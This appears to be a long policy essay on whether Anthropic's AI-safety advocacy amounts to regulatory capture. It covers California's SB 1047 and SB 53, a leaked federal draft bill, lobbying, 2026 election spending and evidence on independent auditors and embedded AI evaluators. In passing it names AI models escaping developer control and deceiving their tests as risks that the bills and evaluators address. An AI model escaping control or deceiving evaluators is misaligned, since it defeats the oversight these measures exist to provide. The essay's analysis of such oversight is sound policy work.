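People still disagree about what Anthropic did. Lansing writes that it "publicly opposed" the bill, while Amodei says that it supported the bill cautiously. Anthropic's two letters explain the disagreement:

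- *23 July 2024.* Anthropic told a legislative committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to punish developers before a catastrophe had happened.
- *21 August 2024.* Legislators had by then accepted many of the changes. Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

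Anthropic declined to support the July version, mildly favoured the August version and formally endorsed neither. Lansing's description fits Anthropic's conduct in July better than its conduct in August.

The July changes did weaken the bill. A penalty after the event does little to deter a developer from risking a disaster that could bankrupt it or kill the people who would have sued. Amodei gave his reasons in a December 2026 post on X, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral about it, and Anthropic, with 500 employees, did not then count as large. He spent weeks negotiating with other companies, but they found even the amended bill too strict. He recalled that an investor had made Mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

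This is an interested party's memory of private conversations, but it fits the public record. The large companies kept opposing the bill after the amendments, and Newsom vetoed it.

In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California bill, SB 53. This law makes large developers publish their safety plans, requires reports of serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European rules, and TechCrunch reported that both OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill.

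| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker terms, then mildly favoured it | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Lobbied against it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it; trade groups that represent it were opposed |

Both bills exempted small developers, SB 1047 through its threshold for training costs, so they are poor examples of rules that keep out competitors. Amodei made this defence in August 2026, after Baker and Sacks had attacked him on a podcast. Kahn reported him as saying that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed frontier developers and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Baker had repeated a rumour that Amodei expected Anthropic to become the only private company in the world. A spokeswoman called it "complete and utter nonsense". The exemptions are better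 evidence than this second-hand rumour because anyone can look them up.

SB 53 could still have helped Anthropic a little. The company already published a safety plan, so the law burdened it less than it would a large competitor that had not published one. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had published plans too, so few large competitors would have faced that extra burden.

Amodei says Anthropic pushed for a stronger SB 53, which is the opposite of what would be expected if it had wanted the bill mainly as an easy substitute for stricter rules. By his account, Anthropic wrote an earlier, stronger draft, and the bill's author made concessions so that another large company would at least stay neutral. He adds that Anthropic later supported stronger bills in several other states, including Illinois.

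Large AI companies in California generally resisted binding rules. Researchers had already suggested that capture was more likely to take this form. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

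Wei and colleagues also asked the experts how companies exert influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping what officials think the problem is, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics, for example through research funding. Shoker's complaint that talk of extinction crowds out other subjects is about agenda-setting, and a study of bills alone would miss it. But Wei and colleagues recorded what experts believed, and they did not measure whether any of these methods had changed a law.

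Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These totals show how much effort the companies put into lobbying, but not whether they were trying to strengthen bills or weaken them. The text of a company's own proposal is more useful evidence of that.

### The leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe how it would have let the government stop a dangerous model:

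1. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer and its models from time to time. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds that the bill covered would have to tell the department within 72 hours.
3. The department would ask a federal court to block the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
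4. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The act sets standards for evaluators, while the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

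Paying evaluators the same fee regardless of what they find doesn't remove this problem, because they still want the developer to hire them again. If an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing next year's contract by 30 percentage points, the report would cost it $1.5 million in expected revenue.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require the court to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from failing to block one.

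His other main objection was to preemption. Both federal bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the Illinois law that Amodei says Anthropic helped pass. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

Hashim, a critic of the draft, credited it with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. The draft also left states free to protect children. A company that talked about extinction to distract people from present harms would have had little reason to preserve laws that address those harms. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a different version of that complaint.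 In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic's safety policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary errors and misuse. The draft is no evidence against her criticism, since its power to block models covered only catastrophes.

Anthropic first defended the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, gave a longer answer, which appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that Anthropic would revise the preemption clause so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down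 a model. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the court's role, saying that the power to halt a model was substantial and that officials might abuse it.

Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, since the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to one of the company's models in June. Mowshowitz took the danger seriously but thought the draft had the order wrong. He argued that the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards, because some AI disasters are irreversible.

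In his December post, Amodei gave another reason for involving courts. He argued that agencies with unlimited power to block products often have no disciplined procedure and may approve things too easily, while agencies that must justify themselves to a judge tend to be more rigorous. He acknowledged that this might look like a defence of Anthropic's interests and that the company was not free of bias. The argument is plausible, but it supports Mowshowitz's procedure just as well, because an agency that must defend its order a week later also has to prepare a case.

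Amodei also said the draft had never been a complete proposal or even the start of a negotiation. He took responsibility for two mistakes, the broad preemption clause and making the text look like a finished bill, and said he had not read the draft. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October. If the draft was only a rough translation of earlier ideas, Anthropic should not have recommended that Congress act on it.

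### Who gains, and whether the public does

The draft would have benefited Anthropic, but not in the way Sacks alleges. Self-certified evaluators and a high bar for blocking would have made the law cheaper for every developer, including start-ups, and protected all of them from state orders. The draft therefore fits the suspicion that AI companies want weak rules better than the suspicion that they want to keep out competitors. Letting developers pay self-certified evaluators also fits the suspicion that companies want friendly evaluators.

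A rule's value to the public depends on what would exist without it. SB 53 added duties where California had none, and its exemptions limited the harm to competition, so it probably serves the public even if it also suits Anthropic. The federal draft would have replaced existing state laws, and Mowshowitz judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) because of how many it would have overridden. The same company can therefore support one rule that serves the public and another that may not.

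Calvin and Amodei also argued about Anthropic's wider conduct. Calvin listed nine actions that he thought inconsistent with the company's warnings. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy that no longer promised to slow down or stop if Anthropic couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei replied with a list of actions that had lost the company money or political favour, such as supporting SB 53, delaying a model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He described some of Calvin's examples as ordinary business and accepted that Anthropic could have handled others better, including the draft bill.

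Some items on Amodei's list are stronger evidence of sincerity than others. Refusing Chinese customers gives up revenue that a company interested only in profit would want, at least if it expected no political reward. Anthropic's support for limits on exports to China is weaker evidence because those limits also hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei conceded that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for every item.

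Critics can more easily check what Amodei promised in his December post. He said Anthropic would support mandatory tests and audits, resident evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and limits that could delay or stop a release. He also said that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. If Anthropic supports a federal bill that overrides stronger state laws and lacks these measures, the suspicion about weak rules will become much more credible.

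### The MisAnthropic Statement

Some people who suspect Anthropic's motives do not want less regulation. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. More than 1,000 people had signed it within a week. The signatories said that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

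*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the announcement in which the center detailed its charges. The center said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause development on its own, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge is the best evidence for the advertising suspicion, because the company both warns about the technology and uses it as a selling point. But someone who sincerely believed that self-improving AI was both powerful and dangerous could say both things, and investors need to know what a company is building. The lobbying charge is true of Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 in July 2024, although Amodei says he was trying to save the bill.

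The organisers have interests too. The center's political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, so it had been on the other side of that negotiation, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Some signatories run AI companies, while others are mathematicians, philosophers and lawyers with no obvious commercial stake.

The signatories also disagree about what is wrong with Anthropic's proposals. They include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who wants strict limits on advanced AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Tegmark would presumably call a rule self-serving if it let Anthropic keep developing advanced AI, while Verdon would more likely object to a rule that held back Anthropic's competitors. Legislators therefore can't learn much from the signatories' shared distrust of Anthropic about whether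 a bill should be stricter or milder.

Many of the safety advocates who signed distrust Anthropic because they believe its warning. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI could kill everyone, argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, published under his user name So8res (2026), that anyone who chooses to build it must also do everything possible to change the conditions that seem to make the race necessary. He complained that Amodei says too little about the danger. When a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Soares wrote, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If Amodei were using extinction as an advertisement, he would probably have taken that opportunity to talk about it.

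## What the accusation did to AI bills and campaigns

An accusation of self-interest can defeat a rule only if it sways someone who has a say in whether the rule is adopted. Legislators and the governor decide on a state bill, and party leaders, a few committee members and the president decide on a federal one. A voluntary agreement depends on the rival companies that would have to join it. Voters decide directly only in elections and ballot measures. Few of these people have said that an advocate's motives determined their choice, so the best way to judge an accusation's effect is to compare what they decided with the reasons they gave and with what they wanted before anyone made the accusation.

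### Two California bills and one governor

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Venture capitalists, start-up founders and some academics argued that it would entrench the largest AI companies, because only they could afford the lawyers and safety staff it would require. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. A company can misjudge its interests, or fear lawsuits more than it values protection from start-ups, but executives probably would not have spent the summer fighting a bill they expected to enrich them.

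Critics had a better-founded complaint about Dan Hendrycks, whose centre's political arm co-sponsored the bill. The bill required yearly outside audits, and Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing. In July 2024 he announced that he would give up his shares. The bill's supporters also questioned the motives of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who wrote an article against the bill while her start-up had money from Andreessen's firm, which was campaigning against it.

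Neither side's charges persuaded many legislators. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it by about three to one in August. But worry about small companies led legislators to exempt anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model, which protected most start-ups that build on other companies' work. Sponsors can use an attack on motives to improve a bill if they treat the attack as a comment on a particular clause.

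Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is nearly the reverse of the accusation that the bill protected large companies by burdening small ones. He had come closer to the critics' view earlier that month, when he told a technology conference that the bill might have a "chilling effect" on open-source developers, but he didn't question its supporters' motives.

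Newsom may have had other reasons. In his veto message, he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Eight of the state's Democrats in Congress had written to him against the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had called it "ill informed". According to Amodei, Newsom was also unlikely to sign a bill that every large AI company opposed. Any of these reasons would explain the veto even if he trusted everyone who supported the bill.

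Newsom asked a panel of experts, including Li, how the state should regulate advanced models. Its June 2025 report emphasised transparency, and Wiener drew on it to expand SB 53, originally a bill to protect whistleblowers.

| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53, as Newsom signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
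| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None |
| Penalties | Tied to the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Employees who raise concerns | Protected | Protected |

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto and said it balanced public protection with a thriving industry. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after its passage that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. None of the largest AI companies had endorsed the bill Newsom vetoed, so if suspicion of corporate motives had guided him, he had more reason to apply it to SB 53.

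SB 53's weaker contents more likely explain the different result. But two bills are a small sample, and politics had also changed. By September 2025 Newsom was one of Trump's most prominent opponents, and Trump's allies wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all.

Sacks accused Anthropic of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" two weeks after Newsom signed the bill, so his post could affect only later laws. Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said Anthropic had backed a state law only because Congress had failed to act.

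### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei called the ban "too blunt" and urged the White House to abandon it, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

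Suspicion of motives helped the case for regulation in that fight. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, withdrew from a compromise with the ban's supporters because she thought it could let large technology companies go on exploiting children and musicians. She was also objecting to self-interest, but on the part of companies that wanted fewer rules. Other senators had different reasons to vote with her. Seventeen Republican governors had objected that the ban took power from the states, and once the compromise had collapsed, senators had little to gain by defending a ban that was going to fail.

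Republican leaders tried to attach a similar override to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He argued in the order that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down, and he gave Sacks a role in carrying out the order.

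This is the most plausible case of the accusation influencing policy, because Sacks, who made it, was also helping to decide what the government did. But he also thought state laws hurt start-ups, which gave him a reason to override them even if he trusted Anthropic. Suspicion may have made him more determined without changing his aim.

Preemption has since become an obstacle to federal safety bills. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that this clause made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. These critics worried that the bill would do too little, and their objection did not depend on who had proposed it.

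### The response to the slowdown call

Three days after Amodei's September essay, Olson argued that distrust of the AI companies made swift oversight unlikely. Congress had still passed no AI safety law by early December, so he was right about the speed, but it is harder to show that distrust caused the delay.

Some of the resistance predated the call. In June, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported Sacks's warning that overregulation could cost America its lead, which he put at six to nine months. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), published before Amodei's essay, reported that senators disagreed over how far to go with the bill that had the best chance of passing that year.

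Trump gave his first answer to reporters in Ireland on 13 September. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) quotes him as saying that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins". Two days later, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make America lose its "edge to China".

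The table sorts the reasons that officials and legislators gave that month.

| Reason not to pass a law soon | Who gave it | Does it depend on the companies' motives? |
|---|---|---|
| China would catch up | Trump, Johnson | No |
| The dangers are exaggerated | Trump, Johnson | Partly |
| Companies can restrain themselves | Johnson, Sacks | No |
| The government already has enough power over them | Trump | No |
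| The companies want regulatory capture | Sacks | Yes |
| The parties disagree, or time is short | Senators Ted Cruz and John Barrasso | No |

People doubt the danger partly because they doubt the motives of those warning about it. If they think executives are advertising, they have a reason to suspect exaggeration. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found that the administration dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving, but she treated competition with China as central to Trump's refusal. A president who believes that a slowdown would let China win will reject it even when the person proposing it has nothing to gain. According to Romoser and colleagues, more than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour of a coordinated slowdown, but Trump's answer didn't change.

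Olson himself gave reasons that had little to do with motives. Many American businesses save money by using open-weight models from Chinese start-ups. These businesses feared that the government would restrict those models, because China seemed unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown. Such a business would resist a slowdown even if it trusted Amodei.

The call did encourage legislators who already wanted rules. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill for government testing of advanced AI (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Senator John Kennedy planned a bill to require a "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban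 superintelligence. Senators told Stanciuc that none of these bills would move (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

None of the Republican senators whom Roll Call quoted that week cited the companies' motives as a reason to wait. Cruz asked whether the parties could agree, and Barrasso mentioned the short timetable. Thom Tillis rejected Trump's word "hoax" and thought the industry should start by regulating itself, which suggests he did not suspect it of writing rules for its own benefit. Cantwell wanted independent testing because she distrusted the industry. By 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) was reporting a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

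Later that day at the White House, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards that he called "morally binding" (CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Amodei attended despite the accusations, and he and Trump had dined privately beforehand and reportedly discussed regulation, as Lansing notes.

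The voluntary standards fit the administration's older preference for minimal rules much better than a fear that AI companies would control their own regulation. Officials who feared that above all would hardly have asked the companies to police themselves. The accusation was probably useful because the leading developers had asked for oversight, and Trump and Sacks needed to explain why the government should refuse it. The charge of regulatory capture let them present the refusal as resistance to the industry.

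The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader, then proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, reports that he wanted the American people, not "a small handful of tech leaders", to decide how AI develops. Olson expected distrust to delay oversight, but Van Hollen used it to argue for oversight.

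Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* describes bills still waiting in committee while members plan for the Congress that meets in January. That Congress could test Olson's argument. If it passes a safety law while people distrust the companies as much as before, then party control and the calendar mattered more than distrust did in September. If it doesn't, distrust will be only one explanation, since Trump can veto bills for reasons that include China.

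### Subpoenas and the "AI safety blob"

Critics have also accused campaign groups of serving somebody's commercial interests. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy went to the home of Nathan Calvin of Encode to deliver a subpoena for documents from OpenAI. Musk was suing OpenAI over its conversion from non-profit control, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his side. Encode also sponsored SB 53, which the legislature was about to vote on. NBC News later counted at least seven non-profits that had received subpoenas after criticising OpenAI.

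Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups that had backed its competitor in court. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode, which had criticised Musk's AI company. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics, because the subpoena also asked for his private messages about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk if it had asked. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

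It was reasonable to ask about funding, since OpenAI's rival Musk had given $10 million to at least one group in the field, the Future of Life Institute, in 2015. But a yes-or-no question could have settled that without requesting a campaigner's messages to legislators, which reveal his strategy whoever funds him. The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, which the legislature passed less than a month later. They did take up small organisations' time and create legal work for them, and may have discouraged others from criticising OpenAI, though nobody has measured this effect.

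According to Olson, industry sceptics made a similar complaint about METR, whose ties to Anthropic they saw as a "non-starter for competitors". METR has long answered such concerns by saying that it accepts free access to models but no payment from AI companies for evaluating them. This removes the most direct incentive to please a developer but leaves a weaker one, because an evaluator needs continued access to do its work.

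Rival companies have more reason to worry about those ties than voters do. A resident evaluator would see a company's unreleased models and internal methods. If the evaluator's staff have friends or former colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor might fear that secrets will leak, even if every published evaluation is fair. Under a voluntary scheme, each company can refuse an evaluator it doesn't trust, so suspicion can block an arrangement without changing any votes in Congress. However, METR had already investigated the hacking incident at OpenAI, which suggests that at least one competitor could work with it. Some people with Washington connections told Olson that they were thinking of founding their own evaluators.

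Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) extends the suspicion to the whole field. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors pay for journalism about the risks, and the resulting fear strengthens demands to give evaluators more power. The foundation objects less to profit than to political control, and fears that people who once tried to police social media will decide what AI systems may say.

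Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who advised OpenAI on a programme of ten $100,000 grants for experiments in public participation. In 2021 he had suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's posts without banning him, such as delaying them for seven days. That history might matter if he were judging whether a chatbot treats politicians fairly, but it has little bearing on whether a model can hack a computer.

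The foundation also reports that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact shows that METR got a test wrong. A critic could cast more doubt on METR's work by repeating an evaluation and getting a different result. The foundation's concern about shared funding is stronger, because ten organisations that depend on the same few donors provide less independent confirmation than ten that don't.

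People have made the accusation against individuals too. Romoser and colleagues report that Sacks and others said Coxon had coordinated his resignation with non-profit groups, and that Coxon said he had acted on his own. Seeking help with publicity would not affect whether his description of Anthropic was accurate. Hubinger, who still worked there, had publicly agreed with that description.

### Money and motives in the 2026 elections

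Both sides of the debate over AI rules spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million, supported candidates who favoured light regulation. Its donors included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded a rival network, Public First, to support safety rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February, which made it easier to accuse candidates who supported AI safety of working for Anthropic.

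Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had worked in the technology industry. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, which imposes safety requirements on frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Bores was running for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Spending on the fight over his candidacy reached about $27 million, according to hashmag.gr's *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες λήγει*.

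The advertisements against Bores attacked his sincerity more than his law. They said he had made money at Palantir, a data company, while it sold technology to the immigration authorities. Bores answered that he had left Palantir because of that work. He also attacked the motives of the advertisements' funders, who included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Voters therefore heard each side accuse the other of hypocrisy, and could have disliked either for reasons unrelated to AI.

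Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, a colleague in the Assembly (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Lasher had once worked for Nadler and had his endorsement, so the result can't easily be credited to the advertisements. The field was also crowded (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*) and included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Mayor Zohran Mamdani stayed out of the contest, but the candidates he endorsed in three other House primaries in the city all won. Support for Israel was one of the deciding issues in two of those races, according to NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026).

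An earlier primary in North Carolina had the opposite result. Nida Allam criticised Representative Valerie Foushee for benefiting from advertisements that Anthropic's money had helped to fund, and Foushee narrowly won. But Foushee was the incumbent and the advertisements also promoted her, so her victory can't show whether the criticism reduced her vote.

Adding up more races would not solve the problem, because political groups choose where to spend. A group that supports 50 candidates, each with a 90% chance of winning without its help, can expect about 45 victories even if its advertisements have no effect. A group that spends mostly on close races will have a worse record, even if it changes more results. To measure the effect of even one attack on a candidate's backers in one race, a campaign would have to choose at random which households receive it, then ask people in both those households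 and the others how they voted.

Legislators may respond to such spending whether or not it works. Someone thinking of sponsoring an AI bill in 2027 can see that Bores wrote one, that a group with $100 million made him its first target, and that he lost. She can't tell how many votes the advertisements lost him, but she may decide not to risk her own seat. A campaign against one candidate could therefore deter other legislators from proposing bills, and voters would never hear about those bills. Bores's law is still due to take effect in New York on 1 January 2027, and the Democrats who chose Lasher were not voting on whether to keep it.

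## How proposals can be made credible

Safety advocates can't prove their motives. METR's refusal of payment from AI companies did not satisfy its critics, nor did Coxon's unvested shares satisfy Sacks. But advocates can write proposals that would work even if the suspicions about their motives were correct. A developer can let others choose who inspects it, ask for a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, or accept limits before it asks for a law. Each choice reduces how much the public has to trust the developer, but also has drawbacks.

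### Who picks, pays and dismisses the evaluator

Many AI safety measures rely on third-party evaluators, who may go easy on a company that hires them. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

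From 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to send the regulator a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

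The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system with four parts:

1. *Assignment.* The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a pool that the researchers had raised. Other plants paid about $480 on average.
3. *Back-checks.* Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
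4. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at plants that still hired their own auditors. The first two rows of the table cover particles in boiler smoke, and the last covers all the pollutants.

| | Plant hired its own auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
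|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not hired it. So the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

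About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors than at comparison plants. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution much, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme readings. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

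The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They introduced its parts together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began. The parts probably depend on one another. An auditor who hopes for more work from the plant has a reason to hide a violation and risk being caught by a back-check. If the regulator assigns auditors at random, hiding a violation wins him no future business, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter him unless the plant bribes him.

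Credit ratings show what happens without such a reform. Companies that sell bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. The early 1970s allow a cleaner comparison, because Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's did not until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did between those years, and that the gap disappeared once both charged issuers.

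In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their work up front, but they could still hope a satisfied customer would come back. Having investors pay instead has problems too, because investors who don't subscribe can often learn the rating anyway, and those who already own a bond may want it to look safe.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Under the Gujarat system, the inspected company no longer controlled the choice of auditor, the payment or the second check. Current plans for AI evaluators provide only part of this independence. The most ambitious involve resident, or "embedded", evaluators like those Amodei proposed in September.

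In October 2026, six METR employees started work at Anthropic with access similar to that of an Anthropic employee. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

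OpenAI's first arrangements were narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms on which the non-profit research laboratory agreed to spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no fee, although OpenAI provides computing and equipment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

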